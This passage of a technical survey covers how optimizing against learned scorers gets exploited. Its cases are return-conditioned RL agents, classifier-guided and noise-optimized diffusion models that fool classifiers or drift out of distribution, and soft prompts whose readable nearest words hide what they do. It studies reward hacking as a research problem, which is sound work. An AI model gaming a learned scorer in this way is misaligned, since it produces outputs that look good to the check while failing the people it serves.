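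Long games make this worse, because a run with a high total needs many good moves in a row. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game without chance in which the first move leads to one of two situations. In the better one, each good move is worth 1 point, but the recorded players made it only 10% of the time. In the worse one, each good move is worth half a point, and they made it half the time. The probability of three good moves in the better situation is 1 in 1,000, while the probability of the six good moves needed to earn the same 3 points in the worse one is 1 in 64. A target of 3 therefore makes the model choose the first move that leads to the worse situation most of the time.

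Only a very high target favours the better opening, and in a 20-step game it would take on the order of ten billion attempts to record one run with a total that high. Methods that estimate the value of each move separately don't need a complete run with that total.

More data extends the theorem's guarantee to rarer targets only slowly. In the version for limited data, a target ten times rarer can require 10,000 times as many recordings for the same guarantee, other things being equal.

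Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024) go further in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, arguing that 1/α grows faster than the target does, so the achieved return must fall as the target moves beyond the data. But the theorem only limits the worst-case shortfall, so the actual shortfall doesn't have to grow as the limit loosens. In Ding's experiments, targets above the data usually improved the results.

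The paper's own example is more convincing. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. The reward peaks at 1 when the number is 0, and falls to 0 at −1 and to −1 at 1. All the recorded choices are close to −1 or 1. If a model fitted a straight line to these points to predict which number earns a reward of 1, it would get −3, which is out of range, so the agent would be stuck at −1.

Yan and colleagues let a Decision Transformer keep training on its own attempts at this problem, but it never found the peak because its new attempts were too similar to the old ones to provide information about the middle. They also tried raising the target gradually to help models that start from low-return data, and this didn't work well either. Marks's plan for online training asks for a high percentile of past scores, so it could stall for the same reason.

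The agent did find the peak once Yan and colleagues added a critic, a second network that estimates the reward for each action. The critic's estimates show which way to change an action to earn more reward, information that a return target doesn't provide.

### When a learned scorer enters

A critic is a learned scorer, so optimizing its estimates creates a risk of exploits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this problem in agents that learn only from recorded data. The critic has no evidence about actions that never appear in the data, and it greatly overestimates some of them. An agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate tends to pick these overestimated actions. The critic also learns from its own estimates of later steps, so the errors build up.

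Rawat cites experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues in which standard algorithms trained on recordings of a mediocre agent performed worse than that agent. Larger datasets widened the gap. A common remedy subtracts a penalty from the critic's estimate where data are sparse.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that the Decision Transformer works without such a remedy because it doesn't optimize a learned score. The failures with return targets fit this explanation. When RvS broke down at high targets and the Decision Transformer failed in the maze, the researchers measured returns in the simulation itself, and the returns were low. These were failures of competence, since no learned scorer was rating the bad behaviour highly.

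The same experiments can't show whether setting a return target keeps an agent from exploiting a flawed reward, because they measure success by that reward. Carey could tell that leaning forward was an exploit because his hopping robot had a separate true score. If the HalfCheetah reward left out something people care about, an agent could reach exactly the return the user requested and still behave badly.

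Developers search over return targets. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people who use RvS normally tune the target by running the agent in its environment, and Ding tried several targets for each task. Such a search rates each target by the reward the agent earns, so it can't directly exploit a critic's errors. It also adjusts only one number, so it has far fewer options than a search over prompts.

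Yang and Zhang's method ties the target to a critic by penalizing the model during training whenever a higher target leads to an action that the critic rates lower. They prove that as the target grows without limit, the model chooses whichever action the critic rates highest. Typing in an extreme target then amounts to optimizing for a learned critic's score. The proof assumes that the data cover every possible action, but real recordings have gaps, and the critic's errors are likely to be largest there. The method has some protection against these errors, because the model also learns to imitate the recorded actions and the penalty stops once the critic's ratings are in the right order.

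Gao and colleagues instead train another network to estimate the highest advantage in the data for each state, and the model uses that estimate as its target. This keeps targets close to the advantages that the rating networks assigned to the data.

Zhou and colleagues also use a learned model to outperform the best recorded run. Their method learns to predict how the environment responds, uses the predictions to simulate new runs, and keeps only those with a predicted return above the best in the data. It then trains a return-conditioned policy on the runs it kept. The policy averaged 91.5 in the maze, well above the best recorded run, and succeeded 48% of the time at moving an object into a tray.

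When Zhou and colleagues switched to a simpler network for predicting the environment, success on the tray task fell to zero. Keeping the runs with the highest predicted returns would favour the predictor's mistakes, which could explain the collapse. Zhou and colleagues think the simpler network may have led the agent to take wrong actions, so that it never imagined a good run. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

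Bagot and colleagues' search over latent goals comes closest to showing a scorer rating inputs too highly, because it rated each task vector by the frozen networks' predictions instead of by rewards from the environment. But they only suspected that overestimates caused the trouble with gradient-based search.

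## Whether guidance improves an image or only fools the classifier

A return-conditioned model can ignore its target. Guidance is harder to ignore because it changes the image at every step of generation to raise a scorer's rating. Optimizing pixels for the rating alone produces the jumbled "cat" image, but guidance also uses a frozen generator, which moves the image towards ordinary pictures.

### How a classifier steers a diffusion model

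Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, often over hundreds of steps. During training, a program adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. At each step of generation, the network calculates a mean μ and a variance Σ from the noisy image x_t, and the sampler draws the slightly cleaner image x_{t−1} from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

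Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered this process with a classifier. Suppose the user wants an image of class c, such as a corgi. By Bayes' rule, each step should follow

$$p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\ \propto\ p(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)\;p(c\mid x_{t-1})$$

The first factor on the right is the generator's usual step, and the second is the classifier's probability that the image shows a corgi. Because each step is small, the logarithm of that probability is nearly a straight line around μ, with gradient g. For a single pixel, adding this line to the logarithm of the normal distribution gives

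$$-\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\Sigma}+g\,(x-\mu)\;=\;-\frac{(x-\mu-\Sigma g)^2}{2\Sigma}+\text{constant}$$

This is the same normal distribution with its mean moved to μ + Σg. Dhariwal and Nichol also multiplied the gradient by a guidance scale s, which moves the mean to μ + sΣg and in effect raises the classifier's probability to the power s. If the classifier gives one image 90% and another 50%, the first gets 1.8 times the second's weight at scale 1 and about 357 times at scale 10.

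With a generator trained without class labels, a guidance scale of 1 was too weak. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of showing the intended class, but they didn't look like it. At scale 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the images meant to show corgis did look like them.

The table gives results for this generator and for one trained with labels. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, so lower is better. Precision estimates the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall estimates how much of the variety in real images the generator covers.

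| Generator | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with labels | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Stronger guidance doesn't always increase exploitation. The classifier's scores were too high for the images at scale 1 and mostly accurate at scale 10. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could increase the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer. However, they had trained their classifier on images with the same kinds of noise that occur during generation, and many later guidance methods skip this step.

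### Guidance without a classifier

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worried that guidance might improve image-quality scores by fooling classifiers instead of by making better pictures. Following a classifier's gradient is also how attackers produce adversarial examples. FID depends on the internal features of an image classifier called Inception, and the Inception score, another common measure, rewards images that this classifier labels confidently.

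Their alternative uses only the generator. During training, they removed the class label from a random 10% to 50% of examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a label and without one. At each step of generation, the sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x,c)-w\,\epsilon(x)$$

Here ε(x, c) is the prediction with the label, ε(x) is the prediction without it, and w is the strength of guidance. The difference between the two predictions shows what makes an image more typical of its class than of images in general, and the sampler exaggerates that difference. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c)/p(x), so the generator contains an implicit classifier. If both predictions were perfect, their difference would point along this classifier's gradient. Real networks make errors, so the combined step generally isn't the gradient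 of any classifier.

On images of 128×128 pixels, FID improved from 7.27 without guidance to 2.43 at w = 0.3, better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol had achieved with a classifier. The method runs the network twice per step, and with half as many steps its FID was slightly worse than theirs, at 3.04. These results show that guidance can improve FID without attacking a classifier, but not how much of the earlier improvement came from such an attack.

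At w = 4, the Inception score rose to 421, from 82 without guidance, but FID worsened to 21.53. The images were less varied, and strong guidance also tended to oversaturate their colours. A developer who looked only at the Inception score would have chosen the strongest setting.

Classifier-free guidance became standard in image generators such as DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and Lu reports that it produces much better images than classifier guidance. But the generator has to learn each kind of condition during training, so developers who want to add a new condition to a finished generator, or steer it with a preference model, still need an outside scorer.

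### Why a large scale can backfire

A generator with a single number as its output shows what happens as the scale grows. Suppose that its outputs follow a standard normal distribution, and that the score is kx, a straight line with slope k. Ideal guidance at scale s is exponential weighting with a β of 1/s:

$$e^{-x^2/2}\times e^{skx}\ \propto\ e^{-(x-sk)^2/2}$$

The outputs again follow a normal distribution with the same spread, but its centre moves from 0 to sk. When sk is 5, a typical output lies five standard deviations from the original centre. The unguided generator produces a value that high only once in about 3.5 million draws, so a scorer trained on its outputs would have seen almost no examples there. The KL divergence is (sk)²/2, or 12.5, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound once the divergence reaches 2.

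The scorer can look accurate on ordinary outputs and still be badly wrong on those that strong guidance produces. Suppose that true quality is x − x²/4 for some feature x of the output, so that quality rises until x is 2 and then falls. The best straight-line fit to the unguided outputs has a slope of 1 and explains 89% of the variation in quality. With this line as the scorer, average quality rises from −0.25 without guidance to 0.75 at scale 2, then falls back to −0.25 at scale 4 and to −1.5 at scale 5. The scorer's average rating rises steadily throughout, reaching 4.75 at scale 5.

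Real samplers can overshoot even when the scorer is right. Exact guidance requires, for each half-finished image, the average exponential of the scaled score over all the finished images it could become. Samplers usually estimate this average from one or a few guesses at the finished image. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) calculates the effect for normal distributions and a score that falls with the squared distance from a target. If the base is a standard normal, the target is 3 and the scale is 1, exact guidance gives outputs centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.58. By the paper's formulas, guidance with one guess per step gives outputs centred at 3.23, beyond the target, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The paper also proves that extra guesses correct this error very slowly.

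They then guided FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When the score was the amount of blue in the picture, a prompt for an artist by candlelight produced a flat blue image with no artist or candles. When the score was the brightness of a circle in the top right corner relative to the rest of the picture, guidance brightened the circle by removing a welder from the scene. With ImageReward, a preference model for images, guidance produced a dramatic picture of a miner but without the requested split between above and below ground.

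Their remedy is to weaken guidance early on, when the finished image is still uncertain, and increase it to full strength by the end. The artist, the candlelight and the welder then stayed in the pictures, which still scored highly. They illustrated these results with a few images, so the experiment doesn't show how often the remedy works. In a separate test that asked for readable words on a neon sign, the remedy helped only slightly. Trying several starting noises and keeping the best image worked much better.

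### Gradients that accuracy tests don't check

The scorer was right that the blue picture was blue, but a classifier can be wrong about what an image shows. Guidance is especially likely to find such errors because it follows the classifier's gradient, and standard training rewards correct labels without checking the gradient. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily while its accuracy and training loss stay the same. Outputs reveal little about gradients because even a tiny ripple in a function can be steep. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000x) changes the function's value by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10.

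Kawar and colleagues used adversarial training to make a classifier's gradients more meaningful. They added diffusion noise to training images, altered the pixels slightly to mislead the classifier, and trained it to give the correct label anyway. They stopped altering each image once it fooled the classifier, because stronger attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier early in training. The resulting classifier's gradients highlighted recognizable features of the object, while the ordinary classifier's gradients looked more like noise.

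They used both classifiers to guide the same generator and measured 50,000 images for each method:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with either classifier produced most of the improvement in FID, and adversarial training added little. But FID itself relies on a classifier, so the comparison by people is more informative. Kawar and colleagues showed raters 200 pairs of images, each made from the same class and starting noise. Among raters who chose a side, the majority preferred the adversarially trained classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The margin was smaller across individual answers, where raters chose the former in 40.4% and the latter in 32.4%, and saw no difference in the rest.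 The ordinary classifier sometimes did better, mostly on lighting, colour and focus. The raters didn't compare either method with unguided images, so the survey can't show how much ordinary guidance improved the pictures.

Bojan, Sellam and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching*, found a similar benefit when using a classifier's gradients to correct small images from a flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model. Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections helped inconsistently. A correction network trained to remove noise, without a classifier, did slightly better than the adversarially trained classifier. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related idea to weight training, taking gradients from a smoothed version of the preference model to reduce exploits.

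### Classifiers that have never seen noise

Training on noisy images gives some protection even without deliberate attacks. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, proved this for a loss, the number that guidance tries to lower, that lies between 0 and C. Averaging the loss over random noise with standard deviation σ limits its slope to

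$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

If C is 1, the slope can't exceed 1.6 when the noise level σ is 0.5, or 8 when σ is 0.1. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to this smoothed loss, so tiny changes in the image affect it less. An off-the-shelf classifier has no such limit. The protection weakens towards the end of generation, when little noise remains.

In one of their tests, an off-the-shelf classifier guided a generator towards an indigo bird. The classifier's loss fell low even though the image didn't show the bird. They also followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps without a generator, and only the noise-trained classifier's images resembled the requested birds. To reduce the problem, they averaged the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the image, because a change that fools the classifier on one copy often fails on another.

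Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, showed that off-the-shelf classifiers can still guide a generator usefully. They trained a classifier on clean photographs of faces to recognize women. Its accuracy fell to chance before the images had received a quarter of the noising steps, and guiding the generator with its raw gradients produced no usable images. They then gave the classifier an estimate of the finished image at each step and used a moving average of its gradients. With these changes, it guided the generator better than a noise-trained classifier did, as measured by FID against real photographs of women. Every method got worse when the guidance scale was too high.

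In a test on larger photographs, the guiding classifier labelled more than 99% of the images as women, but some were men's faces with only slight changes. The FID against photographs of women improved, so guidance had done more than fool the classifier. The 99% figure is still weak evidence of success, because the sampler had adjusted the images to get that label from the same classifier.

### Images that look ordinary and still fool the classifier

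According to *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025), guidance with an off-the-shelf classifier typically produces a realistic image that gets the requested label without showing the requested object. The paper suggests that the generator keeps the image close to natural pictures while the classifier pulls it to the nearest point that gets the right label. That point is often an adversarial example, because adversarial examples often lie imperceptibly close to natural pictures. If this is right, keeping the image close to natural pictures makes the exploit harder to see but doesn't prevent it.

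Work on counterfactual explanations has to avoid images that only fool the classifier. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest meaningful change to a picture that changes a classifier's answer, such as adding a smile to a face. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (Farid, Schrodi and colleagues, 2023) compares the classifier's gradient with the gradient from the generator's own implicit classifier. It divides the image's internal representation into patches and sets the classifier's gradient to zero in any patch where the angle between the two gradients exceeds a threshold. *DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) adopted this filter for scanned documents after finding that direct guidance tended to produce adversarial examples on documents too.

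The filter depends on how well the generator models the requested class, and it can miss mistakes that the generator shares with the classifier. Collins and colleagues looked for mistakes that classifiers have in common. Many classifiers, for example, associate sharks with the sea and may fail to recognize a shark on sand. The researchers steered images towards the boundary between two classes, and the resulting images fooled other classifiers much more often than those from earlier methods did. A second classifier is therefore a weak check on this kind of image.

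Whether guidance improves an image depends on the scale, the classifier's robustness and how closely its gradient aligns with the generator's. Lowering the scale reduces oversaturation, and weakening guidance early on can keep a welder in the picture, but even very weak guidance may be enough to produce an invisible adversarial change. Adversarial training makes such changes harder to find, but it can't restore a missing artist when the score measures only blueness. Restoring the artist requires giving the generator's response to the prompt more weight than the score.

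## Whether ordinary-looking noise guarantees an ordinary image

Unlike guidance, which alters an image at every step of generation, noise optimization changes only the starting noise, looking for noise that leads to a higher-scoring image. Researchers disagree about whether any optimized noise that still looks random is safe to use. It might seem safe because a diffusion model turns random noise into normal pictures.

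### Searching for better noise

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, describe a search, called DNO for short, that works as follows:

1. Draw random noise and generate an image from it with the frozen model.
2. Score the image.
3. Pass the gradient of the score back through the scorer and the generator, to find how a small change in each noise value would affect the score.
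4. Change all the values slightly in the direction that raises the score, then generate a new image and repeat.

Each search improves one image, so a user who wants another has to run the search again. Some samplers also add fresh noise at each step, and Tang and colleagues optimized that noise too. With 50 steps, this gives the search about 50 times as many values to adjust, and the score rose faster in their tests.

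They tried the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the Aesthetic Score, a model that predicts how attractive people find a picture. Three minutes of search per image raised the average score from 5.37 to 7.20, and their longest search reached 8.59. Generating random images for ten minutes and keeping the best reached 6.53. A method that trained the generator's weights for about 12 hours reached 8.94, so freezing the weights did little to limit the achievable score.

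### A black duck turns white

Some exploits use a shortcut in the scorer while the image still looks like the model's normal output. Others produce images unlike anything the model would normally make. Tang and colleagues call these out-of-distribution reward hacking, and their experiments focus on them.

In a small example, a diffusion model was trained to produce points in a ring, between 0.8 and 1.2 units from the centre. The score was highest at a point almost two units from the centre. A search limited to normal outputs would have stopped at the part of the ring nearest that point, but after 1,000 steps every output had left the ring.

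They then gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "black duck" and optimized the image's brightness, the average value of its pixels. Within 50 steps the duck had turned white, although a brighter background would also have raised the score without contradicting the prompt. A picture of a white duck is ordinary, so "out of distribution" here means unlike what the model produces for that prompt.

Tang and colleagues attribute the exploits to the noise. The search moves the noise into regions that random draws almost never reach, where the network can make large errors because it trained on random draws.

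### What typical noise looks like

At its standard image size, Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from 16,384 random values, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The square of each value averages 1, so the vector's squared length is close to 16,384 and its length is close to 128. About 99.5% of vectors drawn this way have a length between 126 and 130.

The all-zero vector is therefore extremely unusual, even though the probability density is highest there. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, give the distribution of the length r of a vector with D values:

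$$p(r)\ \propto\ r^{D-1}\,e^{-r^2/2}$$

The first factor grows with distance from zero because there is more space farther out. The second is the density at a single point, which falls with distance. Their product peaks where r² = D − 1, which for 16,384 values again gives a length of almost exactly 128.

Some noise optimizers penalize only unusual lengths. A vector of 16,384 ones would pass because its length is 128, which is typical of random noise that size, but no random draw would look like that. Checking the average and spread of the values would catch it, but not a random vector sorted from smallest to largest, which keeps the same values but rises smoothly from one end of the image to the other. Hwang and colleagues showed that noise with the right mix of values but the wrong pattern spoiled a picture of a car generated with FLUX.

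Tang and colleagues' penalty divides the vector into pairs of values. One test checks whether the average pair is close to (0, 0), and another checks whether the values have a variance of 1 and vary independently. If there are m pairs and their average is a distance M from zero, the probability of an average at least that far out is at most

$$2\,e^{-mM^2/4}$$

For the vector of ones, this probability is 2e⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶. The all-zero vector passes this test, but its probability under the other test is below 10⁻²⁸⁰. The search then maximizes the score plus a multiple of the logarithms of these probabilities, averaged over random reorderings of the values.

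The penalty can't detect sorting because a sorted vector, once shuffled, looks like any other shuffled vector. Hwang and colleagues add a test of the noise's frequency spectrum, which can detect patterns, but they also shuffle the values before applying it. They still report better scores than earlier penalties achieved.

The penalty on improbable noise helped in Tang and colleagues' experiments. Among images of about the same brightness or darkness, those found with the penalty were more likely to show the animal in the requested colour. The team also optimized the Aesthetic Score and checked the images with PickScore and HPSv2, two preference models that the search hadn't used. With the penalty, neither of these scores fell, and the Aesthetic Score rose about as fast as it did without it. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024) adopts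 the same penalty, on the grounds that image quality suffers badly when the noise stops looking normally distributed.

### Nearby distributions and nearby points

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a small network to adjust any starting noise in a single pass, so that users don't have to run a search for each image. Their safety argument relies on the data-processing inequality, which says that putting two distributions through the same function can't increase the KL divergence between them. If P₀ is the distribution of ordinary noise, P is the distribution of adjusted noise, and G(P) is the distribution of images that the frozen generator makes from P, then

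$$D\big(G(P)\,\|\,G(P_0)\big)\ \le\ D(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

A penalty on the KL divergence of the noise therefore limits the KL divergence of the images. Eyring and colleagues approximate the noise divergence by half the average squared length of the adjustment. This approximation is accurate only if the adjustment varies little from one noise vector to the next. For a noise vector of 16,384 values, their bound on the error is below 1 if the adjustment changes at most 1% as fast as the noise, but about 88 if it changes 10% as fast.

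Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIRA* that limiting the noise is not enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a simplified generator that multiplies a number by θ at each step and adds a random amount. If θ is 100, the random amounts have a variance of 1, and two runs start 0.1 apart, then after 50 steps the KL divergence between the distributions of their results is about 50. A larger θ would increase it.

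The two results are compatible because Zhai and colleagues compare two individual starting points, whereas Eyring and colleagues compare two distributions of starting points. The KL divergence between two different individual starting points is infinite, so the data-processing inequality sets no limit on how different their images can be.

Suppose the same simplified generator takes its starting number from a standard normal distribution. Adding 0.1 to every draw gives a new starting distribution, and the KL divergence between the old and new ones is 0.005. The divergence between the distributions of results is slightly less than 0.005, however large θ is. Multiplying by θ magnifies the shift, but it spreads out the ordinary results just as much.

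Zhai and colleagues' proof doesn't show that optimized images are abnormal, because two very different images can both be ordinary. But a noise vector that looks random can still produce an abnormal image. Suppose a model produces a faulty image once in a million draws, and the scorer rates that image above all others. Someone who draws a million noise vectors and keeps the one whose image scores highest has a 63% chance of getting the faulty image. Its noise vector was drawn at random, so a good test of randomness should not reject it.

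A small shift of the whole distribution can have the same effect. If an optimizer adds the same vector, of length 5, to every noise vector, the typical length rises only from 128 to about 128.1, so a check on length would not detect the shift. But the KL divergence from the original distribution is 12.5, and in the worst case a kind of image that appeared once in a million draws would appear 60% of the time. The data-processing inequality still holds, but it allows this change. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, it gives a useful limit only when the KL divergence is below 2, which requires a shift shorter than 2, or less than 2% of the noise's typical length.

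Eyring and colleagues tested their method with four scorers that take the prompt into account, and measured the results with GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. The adjusted noise raised the GenEval score of SANA-Sprint, a fast image generator, from 0.70 to 0.75. ReNO, which optimizes the noise separately for each image, reached 0.81. Noise optimization can therefore improve images as measured by a separate test. Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint's weights for the same scorers lowered the GenEval score to 0.67. But Eyring and colleagues consider the matching KL penalty impractical for fine-tuning such generators, so part of the difference may come from the penalty rather than from freezing the weights.

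### Penalizing changes in the image

MIRA, Zhai and colleagues' method, penalizes changes in the image rather than in the noise. It compares the images that the optimized noise tends to produce with those from the original noise. This is stricter than requiring an ordinary image, because the result must also stay close to one particular starting image.

The exact KL divergence between the two is too hard to compute, so MIRA uses an approximation based on the size of the network's denoising directions in each run. Two quite different runs can have denoising directions of the same total size and so incur no penalty. Zhai and colleagues leave open how closely the approximation follows the true divergence.

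They compared MIRA with DNO, including DNO's noise penalty, on prompts for 45 animals. When DNO optimized the Aesthetic Score for a picture of a fly, the result scored highly but contained no fly. When it optimized darkness for a white cat, the picture turned almost completely black. The table shows the results for the Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and CMMD measures how far a set of images is from the model's normal output.

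| Measure | DNO | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score (optimized) | 9.044 | 5.646 |
| CLIPScore (higher is better) | 22.959 | 25.964 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| Share of human preferences | 19.7% | 80.3% |

DNO's noise penalty didn't keep its images ordinary, but the comparison doesn't show that penalizing image changes is the better way to gain a given number of points. DNO gained 3.7 points over the unoptimized model's score of 5.367, while MIRA gained 0.3. Zhai and colleagues mention that stopping a search early also gives a better match to the prompt and a lower score. A fairer test would stop DNO once it reached MIRA's score. Picking the best of 50 random images gave an Aesthetic Score of 6.11, higher than MIRA's, although OpenAI's GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images in 62% of those comparisons.

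GPT-4o also rated the unoptimized images above DNO's in most pairs. Its instructions favoured soft lighting and penalized very vivid colours, which would count against DNO's usual style. The 100 human volunteers had no such instructions, so their preference for MIRA is stronger evidence. Their preference was much weaker when the generator was SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and the scorer was HPSv2. MIRA then won 55.75% of comparisons with DNO. The Aesthetic Score depends only on the image, so it can't penalize a missing fly, while HPSv2 also depends on the prompt. That difference may partly explain the smaller gap, but the generator and the prompts changed too.

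### Searching only coarse patterns

Another way to limit the search is to restrict which parts of the noise can change. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) separates the noise into coarse and fine patterns and keeps the fine ones fixed. In its usual setting, this reduces the search from 16,384 values to 64. The method draws candidates for these values, generates and scores an image from each, and moves its next draws towards the best ones, without using gradients.

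Ye and colleagues found that coarse changes to the noise alter an image's layout, while fine changes of the same size have little visible effect. The effect of a change therefore depends on its pattern as well as its size, which qualifies Zhai and colleagues' claim about tiny changes. Because coarse changes have more effect, searching only coarse patterns is also more efficient. With 200 images per search on SDXL, this raised the Aesthetic Score to 6.49, compared with 5.96 for searching all patterns and 5.84 for searching only the fine ones.

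The next table compares their search with keeping the best of 200 random images. Each row is a separate experiment that optimized for the scorer named there.

| Optimized scorer | No search | Best of 200 | Spectral Evolution Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.16 | 23.77 | 23.97 |
| HPSv2 | 27.34 | 30.86 | 31.45 |
| ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.62 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.55 |

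To check for exploits, Ye and colleagues optimized one scorer at a time and rated the images with four others. Their method generally beat the other searches on these held-out scorers too. DNO did worse in a separate demonstration. In one example, 30 steps raised PickScore from 22.85 to 26.64, while unnatural textures came to dominate DNO's images.

The generator can still produce new fine detail in the image when only the coarse noise changes, so Ye and colleagues go too far in saying that fixing the fine patterns makes such exploits impossible. The coarse search also optimised less strongly against the scorer than DNO did, which could explain some of its better behaviour.

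A held-out scorer can share the optimized scorer's mistakes. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, use the same type of image network. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator's weights to raise its CLIP score, which measures how well image and prompt match. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen 7.3% and the score from a second text-image scorer had risen 6.2%, but the scores from two scorers of human preference had fallen 2.8% and 4.4%. A developer who had checked only the second text-image scorer would have missed the drop in the preference scores.

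### Optimizing a text embedding

Developers can also optimize a text input against the same preference models. In text-to-image models, classifier-free guidance combines the prediction for the user's prompt with an unconditional one, made from an empty prompt. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, keep the user's prompt and tune the vectors that represent the empty one. If the prediction for the user's prompt has a weight of 5, the one for the empty prompt has a weight of −4, so changing its vectors can alter the image greatly. Kim and colleagues argue that this is safer than changing the noise because text vectors carry meaning, so moving them should change what the picture shows, while a search over noise can add meaningless patterns that raise the score. They also penalize moving the vectors far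 or changing the generator's predictions too much.

They optimized PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used three other scorers as checks. Their PickScore and HPSv2 figures are on a scale 100 times smaller than Ye and colleagues'.

| Scorer | No optimization | DNO | Tuned empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (optimized) | 0.218 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| HPSv2 | 0.279 | 0.290 | 0.294 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.232 | 5.075 | 5.431 |
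| ImageReward | 0.339 | 0.396 | 0.946 |

The tuned empty prompt beat DNO on the optimized scorer and on all three held-out ones, so its advantage over DNO, unlike MIRA's, can't be due to a smaller gain in the optimized score. DNO lowered the Aesthetic Score, which suggests some of its PickScore gain came from an exploit.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using text vectors. At each denoising step, Kim and colleagues' method draws several candidates for the next, slightly cleaner image and keeps the one with the best predicted score, so it searches over noise as well. Like soft prompts, the tuned text vectors can also take values that no written prompt produces, and only the penalties discourage this.

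## Whether optimized prompts can be read

Kim and colleagues tuned vectors that replace an empty text prompt. The vectors aren't words, so nobody can check them by reading. The prompt optimizer GEPA produces readable prompts because a language model writes them. Some other methods don't use a model to write the prompt, such as tuning a soft prompt by gradient descent or building a text prompt by swapping one token at a time. Reinforcement learning can also train a model to write prompts.

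### Reading a soft prompt by its nearest words

An obvious way to read a soft prompt is to replace each of its vectors with the token whose vector is closest. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), this normally produces gibberish, and the gibberish has none of the soft prompt's benefit when given to the model.

The nearest words can also be perfectly readable and have nothing to do with what the soft prompt does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, chose a text, such as the instruction for a different task, and tuned a soft prompt to solve a classification task while staying close to that text. If p is the soft prompt, L(p) its error on the task and e the vectors of the chosen text's n tokens, they minimized

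$$L(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\|p-e\|^2}{n}$$

A larger γ keeps the soft prompt closer to the chosen text. They mostly set it to 0.01.

Khashabi and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on five tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The 62 chosen texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences. On average, the words nearest to the tuned prompt overlapped with the chosen text by about 94%, which usually means one wrong word, and accuracy was less than 2% lower than with a freely tuned soft prompt. On the film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%. They tested only irrelevant texts, but expect the same result with contradictory ones, such as an instruction to give every review the opposite label.

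Soft prompts lost about 1.5% of accuracy whether their nearest words correctly described the task or resembled irrelevant text. The overlap between a prompt's nearest words and the text it was meant to resemble stayed below 60% with only four tokens, but was nearly perfect with 14 or more. The accuracy loss was smaller in larger models, falling from 1.2% in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest.

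Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors have the same nearest token. The later layers of a deep network can turn small differences between these vectors into very different outputs. The nearest token therefore leaves out the information that makes the soft prompt work.

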